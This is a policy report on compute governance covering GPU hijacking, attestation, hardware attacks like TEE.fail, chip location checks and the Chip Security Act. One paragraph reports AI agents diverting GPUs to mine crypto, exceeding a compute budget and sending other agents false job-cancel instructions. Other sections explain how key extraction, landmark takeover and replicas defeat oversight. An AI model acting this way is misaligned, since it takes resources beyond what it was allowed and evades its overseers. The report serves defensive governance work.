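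### What has happened and what remains a projection

By late 2026, investigators had documented covert mining, resale of model access and the use of other people's models to run cyberattacks. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in summer 2026 attackers sent it the complete instructions for an automated hacking tool. The attackers expected the decoy's model to plan break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the incident is good evidence of intent but little evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

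Counts of attacks need the same caution, because they cannot be converted into stolen GPU-hours. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people looking for models to use or trying stolen keys. Another set of decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign researchers named Operation Bizarre Bazaar (Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*). These figures show that strangers will soon find an unprotected AI service.

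General statistics on cloud break-ins are also an imperfect guide to hijacking. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers attacks of every kind. In the second half of 2025, attackers got in through software flaws in 44.5% of cases, weak or missing credentials in 27.2% and configuration mistakes in 21%, according to TechRadar's *The cloud threat landscape is rapidly shifting*. Credentials probably matter more in LLMjacking, where a working key is itself the target.

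The hijacking that would matter most to compute governance, an outsider training a large model on someone else's GPUs, is still hypothetical, and none of these cases involved it. It would take thousands of closely linked chips for weeks, and the owner would almost certainly notice. As with rented chips, a barred developer would find it easier to run a finished model, and could move the work whenever an owner shut it out. Smaller training jobs, such as adapting an existing model, fall between the two in difficulty and could fit on a few servers over a weekend.

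AI systems have also taken compute without authorisation, on a small scale. ROME, an AI agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team presented in *Let It Flow* (2025), diverted GPUs from its own training to mine cryptocurrency without instructions to do so (Axios, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, 2026). In an experiment in *RSIGym* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 used about $0.06 of model access outside its budget before the researchers stopped it. Agents sharing a GPU cluster in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sent each other false instructions to cancel jobs. An agent that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill in May 2026 wasted compute but did not hijack it, because its operator had given it the account (Cross, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, 2026). An AI system that keeps itself running on stolen compute remains a projection.

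### How owners detect a hijack

Owners have four main sources of evidence: bills, power draw, network traffic and job records.

Bills are best at revealing large, sudden thefts from cloud accounts. They can still arrive too late, since an attacker can do six figures of damage in a day. Google's researchers therefore recommend spending caps as well. Small thefts can escape notice. The Digital River intruder cost the company roughly $8,000 a month, which is easy to miss in a large cloud budget. The only bill a company gets for using its own GPUs is for electricity.

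Power draw is hard for an intruder to disguise, because a busy GPU uses far more electricity than an idle one. A meter can reveal work on a server that should be idle, but it is little help on a cluster that is always busy, because it cannot distinguish one user's job from another's. An eight-GPU B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, or 0.14% of the power of a 10-megawatt site. A reading for the whole building will not reveal that load, so the owner needs a meter on each rack or server.

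Network monitoring can catch a hijacked machine contacting an unfamiliar address. The Alibaba team discovered ROME's behaviour this way, although they first took the firewall alerts for a configuration error or an ordinary break-in. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, they understood what had happened only after matching the times of the alerts to the agent's activity. Monitoring can miss mining, which sends little data, and the Ray attackers also encrypted their data to look like normal web traffic. An insider who runs a job and carries the results out later may create no suspicious traffic.

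Job records list who ran what, on which machines and for how long. They can expose an insider whose jobs are unrelated to their duties, but only if someone reads the records. Intruders can falsify the records or work around them. On one hijacked cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs at 0% use while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. The attackers also used only about 60% of the CPUs, to avoid causing an obvious slowdown.

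Comparing sources that an intruder would have to falsify separately is more reliable than trusting any one of them. If the job records show an idle server but the power meter shows a busy one, something is wrong. This comparison would probably have exposed the hidden GPU mining on Ray clusters. It would not expose a thief with valid credentials, because the bill, the power draw and the job records would all be consistent with a customer using the service. Red Sky Alliance points out that the cloud provider cannot tell such a request from a legitimate one by looking at the request alone. The account holder has to recognise that nobody in the company made it.

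Regulators depend on owners for this information, and an owner cannot report a hijack it has not noticed. A dishonest owner could also run a forbidden training job and blame an intruder. To disprove this, the regulator would need job records that the owner could not have altered.

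## What it means for installed compute to be secure

An owner who wants to keep thieves out of a data hall and a regulator who wants job records that the owner could not have altered are both asking for security, but they need different things. Installed compute can be secure in four ways:

- The hardware stays at the site where its owner and the authorities believe it to be.
- Only authorised users run jobs on it.
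- Users' data and model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished model) stay secret.
- Outsiders can trust the chip's own reports about itself.

A site can have one of these without the others. A hijacked server stays in its rack while strangers run jobs on it. Secrecy can fail even when every user is authorised. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that if a system does not properly clear a GPU's memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read data left there. A smuggled server may sit in a well-guarded Chinese data hall, run only its new owner's jobs, protect that owner's secrets and truthfully report that its chips are genuine, even though the law forbids it to be there.

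An AI developer that rents GPUs cares most about secrecy. A regulator enforcing a limit on training needs to know where the chips are and what they are running. Good locks do not help the regulator if the chips' owner is breaking the rule. The regulator depends heavily on the chips' own reports.

### How attestation works

Attestation is a chip's cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. It usually works like this:

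1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device.
2. The chip measures its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it, by computing a short digital fingerprint. Changing any part of the firmware changes the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the measurement with its key or with another key derived from the same secret. It normally includes a random number chosen by the checker, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
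4. The checker, called the verifier, confirms that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and compares the measurement with reference values for approved firmware.
5. If everything matches, the chip passes, and a customer may then send it confidential data or the keys to decrypt a model.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for GPU owners, follows these steps. A program on each server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with reference values generated when it builds the firmware. The owner sees a pass or a fail and can run the check daily or on demand.

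Nvidia therefore supplies the key, the reference values and the verdict. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the hardware vendor usually controls the keys in such systems, and argues that the choice of who holds them has significant policy implications. An American regulator might be content to rely on Nvidia, but a foreign government checking compliance with a treaty might not, since it would have to trust a company bound by American law.

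Passing an attestation check shows that a GPU is genuine and running approved firmware. It does not identify the chip's owner or the job it is running. To learn about the job, a verifier needs confidential computing, which runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates even from the data centre's administrators. On Blackwell systems, the verifier needs two reports, one from the CPU covering the program's virtual machine and one from the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has been verified. But the CPU's report covers only the software loaded at launch, and that software might later fetch and run something else.

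Fleet Intelligence offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin only. It monitors the temperature, power and performance of Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but does not attest them. Hopper hardware can attest, so this limit comes from the service. Nvidia's hardware support for confidential computing began with Hopper (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), and the security design in *PAL\*M* (2026) relies on H100s reporting their firmware in that mode. But Hopper's protection is weaker than Blackwell's. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 leaves its own memory and its links to other GPUs unprotected, while the Blackwell generation encrypts both. The A100 came before Hopper and has no hardware support for confidential computing.

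The fleet service's attestation therefore doesn't cover the H200s that the United States may license for China, although export officials have particular reason to track the later use of those chips. Gu and colleagues also point out that parts of the system are proprietary and undocumented, which makes Nvidia's claims hard for outside experts to check.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025 researchers published several attacks on the trusted execution environments in server CPUs. WireTap and Battering RAM affected systems with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5. In each attack, the attacker opens the server and fits a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it writes, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who sees enough repetitions can work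 out secrets without breaking the encryption.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. They extracted an attestation key from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report falsely stating that unprotected software was running in a protected environment. They could also present another computer's GPU attestation as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running GPU work without protection.

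The researchers exploited the GPU's reliance on the CPU, so they did not have to take a key from a GPU. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists this reliance as a gap in Blackwell, whose memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected CPU.

No fix is likely soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair the encryption on current processors with an update. Intel (2025) maintains that its protections are not meant to cover physical attacks of this type, and AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). According to Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel once sold consumer processors with encryption that resisted this kind of attack, but dropped the feature partly because it slowed them down.

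Some attacks use only software and don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor introduced in 2021. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so once an attacker has it, replacing those keys in an update does not help. The result applies to one older generation, but servers of that age are still in use.

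The chipmakers' position is reasonable for their usual customer, a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and worries about hackers or a dishonest administrator. The provider keeps strangers away from its servers. In compute governance, the suspect may own the building, employ the technicians and have months to work undisturbed. The owner then has physical access to any secret key stored in the machine to check on them.

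Sakurai proposes that an organisation certify the identity number of every CPU it manages. The verifier would accept reports only from listed processors, and each check would take about five milliseconds. A forged report still carries the identity of the processor whose key leaked, so one compromised server could not impersonate a thousand others. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine. But the scheme assumes that the organisation is honest and guards its own servers. If a regulator kept the list instead, it would have to inspect the machines, seal them and return to check the seals.

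This is close to the standard in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which recommends that governance hardware make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than try to make it impossible. Attestation is still useful by that standard. It can catch altered firmware, stop most outsiders and force a cheating owner to open many servers, which takes labour and may leave traces. On its own, though, it is weak evidence that an owner willing to do that isn't cheating.

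### Tampered firmware and counterfeit parts

Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so malicious code in it can survive even when the operating system is completely reinstalled. They pay particular attention to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. Researchers have found flaws in these controllers that leak passwords or give an intruder full remote access.

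Those flaws are real, but Guo and Tomlinson give no example of an attack on an AI data centre through tampered firmware. They also warn that governments could plant hardware backdoors in servers or AI chips, but the supply-chain attacks they cite all involved software. In December 2022, for instance, attackers inserted a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models. Another threat has been demonstrated only by researchers, who showed in 2025 that repeatedly accessing a GPU's memory in certain patterns can corrupt nearby data and badly reduce a model's accuracy.

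The best-known counterfeits are the replica servers in the Super Micro indictment, which allegedly only had to fool people who were counting servers. A working counterfeit GPU with a hidden backdoor would be far harder to make and is so far only a concern. Attestation should expose either kind of fake, because neither would have a key certified by Nvidia, but inspectors have to switch the machine on to use it. Attestation isn't an option with an A100, so inspectors would need to rely on performance tests or a close physical examination.

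Shortages may make these problems worse. Guo and Tomlinson blame intense demand for a supply chain that is "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured". SecurityWeek reported a Lava Labs analysis that found GPU scarcity often leads new AI data centres to accept less suitable processors with weaker isolation. Neither source measures how often shortages lead to a security compromise.

### Security levels and standards

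The most widely used security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It has five levels, each defined by the most capable attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in routine operations |
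| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

No company met SL3 when Belfield wrote in September 2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft of an SL5 standard, aiming to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They focus on features that owners cannot add quickly, such as shielded buildings and new security functions in chips.

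Under the draft, the most sensitive models would sit in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave, which would make theft slow. Copying one terabyte of model weights over an outgoing link of one megabit per second would take about three months, even for an intruder who had defeated every other defence.

These levels measure protection against an attacker, so a company could reach SL5 while using its own chips for an illegal training run. High security can also make outside checks harder. The SL5 network has no connection to external networks, so its GPUs could not send daily reports to Nvidia over the internet. A regulator would need a verifier inside the site, or someone to carry the reports out.

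More limited designs may be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites that only run finished models and concludes that they could be built with proven technology. These sites would require fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, which would not suit most commercial operators.

None of these standards is compulsory. Guo and Tomlinson's draft is also voluntary, and it covers only the computing environment, leaving the building, the staff and the supply chain to a separate project. Comments on the draft closed in September 2026, and the law firm Wiley thinks the final version may be included in federal contracts (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). The European standards body ETSI published its own requirements in June, including a ban on remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts (Help Net Security,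 *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*). Speakers at a NIST workshop in July presented three more efforts, including a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

### Security conditions on exports

Export law can make security compulsory. In 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let approved foreign data centres receive AI chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security and accept visits from US officials. The Diffusion Rule split the programme in two and added more detailed security requirements. Because BIS no longer enforces that rule, the programme's legal status is unclear.

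The conditions on H200 exports to China and the November 2026 rule on remote access are in force, but they deal more with who runs jobs on the chips than with whether model weights stay secret.

These conditions apply only when an export or transfer needs permission. A neocloud that buys GPUs in Texas and installs them in Ohio needs no export licence, so it doesn't have to meet the conditions.

### Chips already sold

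Owners can add some protections after buying a chip. Nvidia's monitoring program runs on Hopper servers that customers bought years before the service existed. The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs, and Ansari describes proposals to adapt them so that a chip stops at a licensed limit. But the counters are meant for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest form of metering against someone determined to cheat.

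No update can give a chip a secret key or memory encryption that its circuits don't support. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If work began now, metering would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

#### How many chips are installed

No public register records how many data-centre GPUs are running, but power capacity allows a rough estimate for neoclouds. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, enough to run 4.6 million B300s at 1.75 kilowatts each, or 3.4 million if cooling and other equipment add a third to the power each GPU needs. The world total is probably more than twice the neocloud figure, because hyperscalers buy more from Nvidia than all its other customers combined and also use chips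 designed by Google and Amazon. For China, Epoch estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of the stock, which implies a total of around 2 million H100 equivalents, using the midpoint of its range.

Fast growth soon makes older chips a small part of this total. Suppose every new GPU has a certain security feature from today, the number of installed GPUs grows by a factor of g each year, and owners scrap none. After t years, the share without the feature is 1/g^t. At 75% annual growth, the rate in Nvidia's latest revenue forecast, that share falls to 10% in just over four years. At 30% growth, this takes almost nine years. Revenue overstates growth in the number of chips when prices are rising, so reaching 10% could take longer than four years.

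Older chips do not become fewer as their share of the total shrinks. If 7 million GPUs lack the feature today, 7 million will still lack it when they make up only a tenth of the total, minus any that owners scrap. A regulator could then report 90% coverage while more than enough unprotected chips remained for a secret training project.

#### How long chips stay useful

Large cloud companies have generally written off the cost of their servers over five or six years, but a chip can be worth running for longer. The H100 dates from 2022 and still rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026. An eight-GPU H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs around 12.5 cents per GPU-hour. The rent would have to fall by 96% to drop below the cost of electricity.

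An operator may replace a working chip much earlier, because a newer one does more with the site's limited electricity. The operator can sell the old chip to a buyer with spare power. Nobody publishes a count of these sales, but the B300 resales after the November rule and the Chinese trade in A100 servers suggest an active market. Resale weakens any security that depended on the first owner. If that owner forgets to withdraw a machine's certificate under a scheme like Sakurai's, the buyer can present the machine as a server in a guarded data centre.

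Old chips may suit someone trying to evade the rules. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled a developer that splits its hardware among sites too small to need registration under a strict proposed limit equivalent to 16 H100s. The A100 was often the best choice because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. Rahman estimated that 625 sites with 50 A100s each could, within two years, match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. The hardware would cost about $441 million, and the resulting model would be only as good as one trained with about a third of that compute in an efficient central run. However, none of the 31,250 GPUs would support attestation.

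### Whether owners spend too little on security

Many proposals for mandatory security rest on an economic argument about the owner's incentives. It has four premises:

1. An owner buys a security measure only if the measure saves the owner more than it costs.
2. Losing control of chips can also harm the public, for example by supplying a developer who is evading the law.
3. The owner does not pay for that public harm.
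4. Some measures would prevent enough total harm to justify their cost, but would not save the owner enough to be worth buying.

If all four are true, owners spend less on security than the public would want. Suppose a measure costs $200,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of losing ten B300 servers from 3% to 1%. The servers are worth $5.5 million, so the measure saves the owner an average of $110,000 a year, and the owner declines it. If the theft would also do $10 million of harm to other people, the total saving is $310,000 and the measure is worth buying. (The costs and probabilities here are illustrative.)

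The usual reply is that scarcity already gives owners strong reasons to guard their hardware. Each stolen server could have earned $250,000 to $390,000 in rent during the wait for a replacement. Including that rent raises the loss from the theft to between $8 million and $9.4 million, and the annual saving from the security measure to between $160,000 and $188,000. In this example, scarcity closes most of the gap between the owner's saving and the cost of the measure, and a slightly cheaper measure would be worth buying even without regulation.

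The second and third premises can also be challenged. Ten missing servers would barely change the world's computing power, so a single theft may do almost no public harm, and the harm may become serious only when many chips disappear. Owners also bear some of the wider harm, since tenants can sue or leave, insurers can raise premiums, and BIS can refuse future exports.

Scarcity gives owners the most reason to prevent theft of the chips themselves. Hijacking takes computing time from the owner, and scarcity makes that time more valuable, but a small hijack may still cost less than the monitoring needed to catch it. Stolen model weights often belong to a tenant, so the data-centre owner may lose little beyond its reputation. In 2024 RAND judged that protecting weights adequately would need far more investment than companies seemed likely to make, although leading models have since become more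 valuable, which gives developers more reason to pay for protection.

Owners have the least reason to pay for reports that outsiders can trust. An honest owner gains little from proving its honesty unless a customer or regulator asks, and an owner who plans to divert chips or run a forbidden job benefits if reports are easy to forge. Scarcity adds to the incentive to divert chips by raising their resale price. A government with a limited enforcement budget would therefore do better to require attestation and tamper-evident job records than stronger physical security, because most owners of half-million-dollar servers already want to protect them physically.

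## Checking where installed chips are

Attestation can confirm that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. An authority can check a chip's location by timing how quickly it replies to a signal, sending someone to look at it, or ordering the owner to produce it. Cost matters because BIS, which would have to organise the checks, is small. The Trump administration requested $450 million for it in fiscal 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave it short of resources.

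### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification, also known as ping-based verification, relies on a physical limit. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies quickly cannot be far away. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, known as a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
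3. The landmark stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

If t is the round-trip time in seconds between a landmark and the chip, the chip is at most 200,000 × t / 2 km from the landmark. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts it within 100 km. Measuring from several landmarks gives a circle around each, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

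Any delay increases the measured distance. If the chip takes a millisecond to sign, or a busy router holds the message for that long, the circle's radius grows by 100 km. A landmark can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, which removes most of the effect of congestion.

Suppose an owner reports that a server is in Singapore when it is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A chip in Singapore might reply to a landmark there in 2 milliseconds, which would put it within 200 km. With the chip in Shenzhen, the signal has to travel 5,200 km there and back, which takes at least 26 milliseconds even along a perfectly straight cable. A delay that long would not confirm that the chip is in Singapore, but it would not prove that the chip is in Shenzhen either, because Bangkok, Manila and Jakarta are also within 2,600 km of the landmark.

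The smuggler can delay the chip's replies to hide its position, but this only makes the chip look further away. The chip can't reply early, because it has to receive the random number before signing it. A slow reply is enough to escape a rule that flags only chips shown to be in China, but it counts against the owner if the rule flags every chip not shown to be near its registered address.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could also shorten the delay by using private fibre and other fast links. This works if the authority bases its estimates on ordinary internet traffic, which takes detours. If it assumes an effective speed of 100,000 km per second, a chip in Shenzhen that replies in 26 milliseconds over a direct private line would appear to be only 1,300 km from Singapore. Using the speed of light in fibre instead prevents this, but makes the circles wider for honest owners. Radio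 signals travel faster, at nearly 300,000 km per second, but even they would need more than 17 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and back.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for tracking, puts it at about 50 miles. Accuracy depends heavily on how close the nearest landmarks are. Either level of accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. GPS is much more precise, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the method, describes GPS as easier to falsify.

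The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. At early-December prices in China, $12.5 million would buy four B300 servers.

### When the key leaves the chip

The test measures the distance to whatever holds the secret key. If a smuggler extracts the key from the chip in Shenzhen and copies it to a cheap computer in Singapore, that computer can sign the landmark's random numbers and reply within a millisecond or two. The smuggled chip then appears to be in Singapore for as long as the smuggler keeps the computer running.

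*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting this key as the main security problem for on-chip location checks. Although it targeted a CPU, the TEE.fail attack showed that equipment for extracting keys can be cheap. If extraction means opening each machine, a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to repeat the process 10,000 times, which may be too much trouble. A software flaw that exposed the keys remotely would remove that obstacle.

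*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware, which a smuggler could not copy to another computer as easily as a cryptographic key. The prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A working system would have to stay extremely accurate across a much larger fleet. If it wrongly rejected one GPU in 1,000, a daily check of 100,000 GPUs would produce 100 false alarms a day.

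An adversary who takes over a landmark doesn't need a key, because they can make the landmark report any response time. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries, along with a central registry that ties each chip to a site. Without the registry, there would be no record of where a chip should be to compare with its measured location.

### Inspecting the hardware

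Avellar and Grunewald compare delay-based checks with five other ways to establish a chip's location. They rate a method's effectiveness as high if it is difficult for anyone to evade, including a well-resourced buyer with state links, medium if a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and low if a moderately resourced adversary could do so alone. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests.

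| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Low | Not invasive | Forge the papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Stage replicas |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Replace the live feed |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Alter or generate the video |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Swap serial numbers or send a replica |
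| Delay-based check | High | Not invasive | Extract the key or take over a landmark |

Document checks trace a random sample of chips through their shipping and sales records. Foreign resellers' records are hard to obtain, so Avellar and Grunewald think these checks are mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

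Before an on-site inspection, the owner supplies a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors check the staff's credentials, compare a random sample of chips with the list and photograph what they find. Because replica servers allegedly passed for real ones in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch a chip on and run its attestation check.

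An inspector needs to know which chips should be at a site, and BIS's records of past shipments are a poor substitute for a current inventory. BIS already requires foreign data centres in its Validated End User programme to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could extend that duty to other data centres. Even a rough total can help. An inspector can tell that something is wrong without checking serial numbers if a company has bought 5,000 servers and its only building has room for 500.

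Video saves the inspector a trip but makes deception easier, since software can now generate convincing live video of a data hall. Fixed cameras can film one another, so anyone who tampers with one appears on another. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the inspector gives unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Visiting a declared data centre tells chip inspectors nothing about undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same limitation. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to draw on much broader information about each country.

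Under a random return request, BIS would pick chips by serial number from a central registry and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Data centres already remove faulty GPUs. One study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s needed about 0.45% of its GPUs replaced each year. BIS could lend replacements while it examined the requested chips. Returning chips from liquid-cooled racks would be more difficult because the parts in those racks are harder to remove than a card in an ordinary server.

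CSET's researchers are less confident in mail-in inspections. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four of their criteria: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Mail-in inspections fall short on security. The researchers' doubts seem justified for small requests, because a smuggler could carry a few chips on a direct flight from Shenzhen to Singapore, which takes about four hours, and hand them to a courier within the deadline. A request for several hundred chips at once would be much harder to meet this way.

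### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips on the owner's list is missing, and the inspector checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, the chance that 300 random checks will find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This probability barely depends on the size of the fleet, provided the fleet is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work almost as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. The number of checks needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the missing share, which is about 60 checks if 5% of the chips are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1% are missing.

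Which chips an inspector checks matters as much as how many. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so checking all eight GPUs in one server gives little more information than checking one. If 1% of servers are missing, an inspector who checks all 304 GPUs in 38 randomly chosen servers has only a 32% chance of detecting a missing server. To reach 95%, the inspector has to check one GPU in each of about 300 servers.

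Replicas weaken the test further. If half of the replicas fool the inspector, the chance of detection with 300 well-spread checks falls to 78%, and if all of them do, it falls to zero. The calculation also assumes that the list is complete, because inspectors can't sample a chip that was never listed.

A missing GPU does not prove diversion. If owners replace 0.45% of their GPUs a year and update their lists only annually, a sample of 300 listed GPUs taken just before the update would include, on average, more than one that had been replaced. The inspector would then need repair records to tell a broken GPU from a smuggled one.

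Delay-based checks can cover every connected chip every day, without sampling. CSET's researchers compared them with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner reports that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. The result depends on the range of assumptions in the model, and Feldgoise also said that ping-based checks had serious limitations. CSET, like Avellar and Grunewald, favours using inspections to follow up suspicious results, which is sensible because a visit can settle whether a chip that replied slowly has been moved.

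### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that partly does this. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built a location feature, which it had demonstrated privately and which would be an optional software update. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence that month and confirmed it could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

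According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service combines data from the servers with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, and also attests firmware and monitors the condition of GPUs.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to begin a series of congressional hearings, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use its records in BIS audits to verify the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after shipment. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*).

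Fleet Intelligence is a large trial, covering more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but that is a small share of the total. Nvidia's neocloud partners could power 3.4 million to 4.6 million B300s by the end of 2026. 100,000 GPUs would be 2% to 3% of that number, even if all of them belonged to neoclouds.

The requirement will raise that share, but it applies only to neoclouds. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly bought servers as if for its own use. A similar buyer could fall outside the requirement unless it also rented out GPUs. Chips that reach China through a front company will probably never run the software. The tool is more likely to catch a real cloud company that later sells or moves some of its machines, because those machines would stop reporting or start replying more slowly.

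If many of a customer's GPUs stop reporting to Nvidia through the tool, Nvidia will have a warning sign and may have a legal duty to investigate it. This gives Nvidia a reason to follow up, but it also sells the chips, runs the checking service and decides which customers to keep.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks mandatory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have required location verification within 180 days and then a study of further security mechanisms. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

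The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's central provision. Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with the techniques available at the time.

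The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals, any one of which would be enough. CAIS Action Fund points out that on-site audits would suit data centres with no outside connection, where chips could not respond to pings. The bill expressly does not require a kill switch, so it would help the authorities find a misplaced chip but would not oblige anyone to disable it.

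These options differ greatly in strength. A company's attestation is only its own statement, unlike the signed report that a chip produces. If the department accepted such statements alone, the Act would add little to the paperwork that front companies already forge. CSET recommends that BIS accept any method that meets its four criteria. For now, only physical inspections and ping-based checks would meet them.

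The wording also limits what the Act would do for installed compute. A chip already abroad when the requirement takes effect would be covered only if someone re-exported or transferred it. A server travelling from Oakland to Fort Worth would not need a mechanism, though manufacturers might find it simpler to put the same firmware on every chip.

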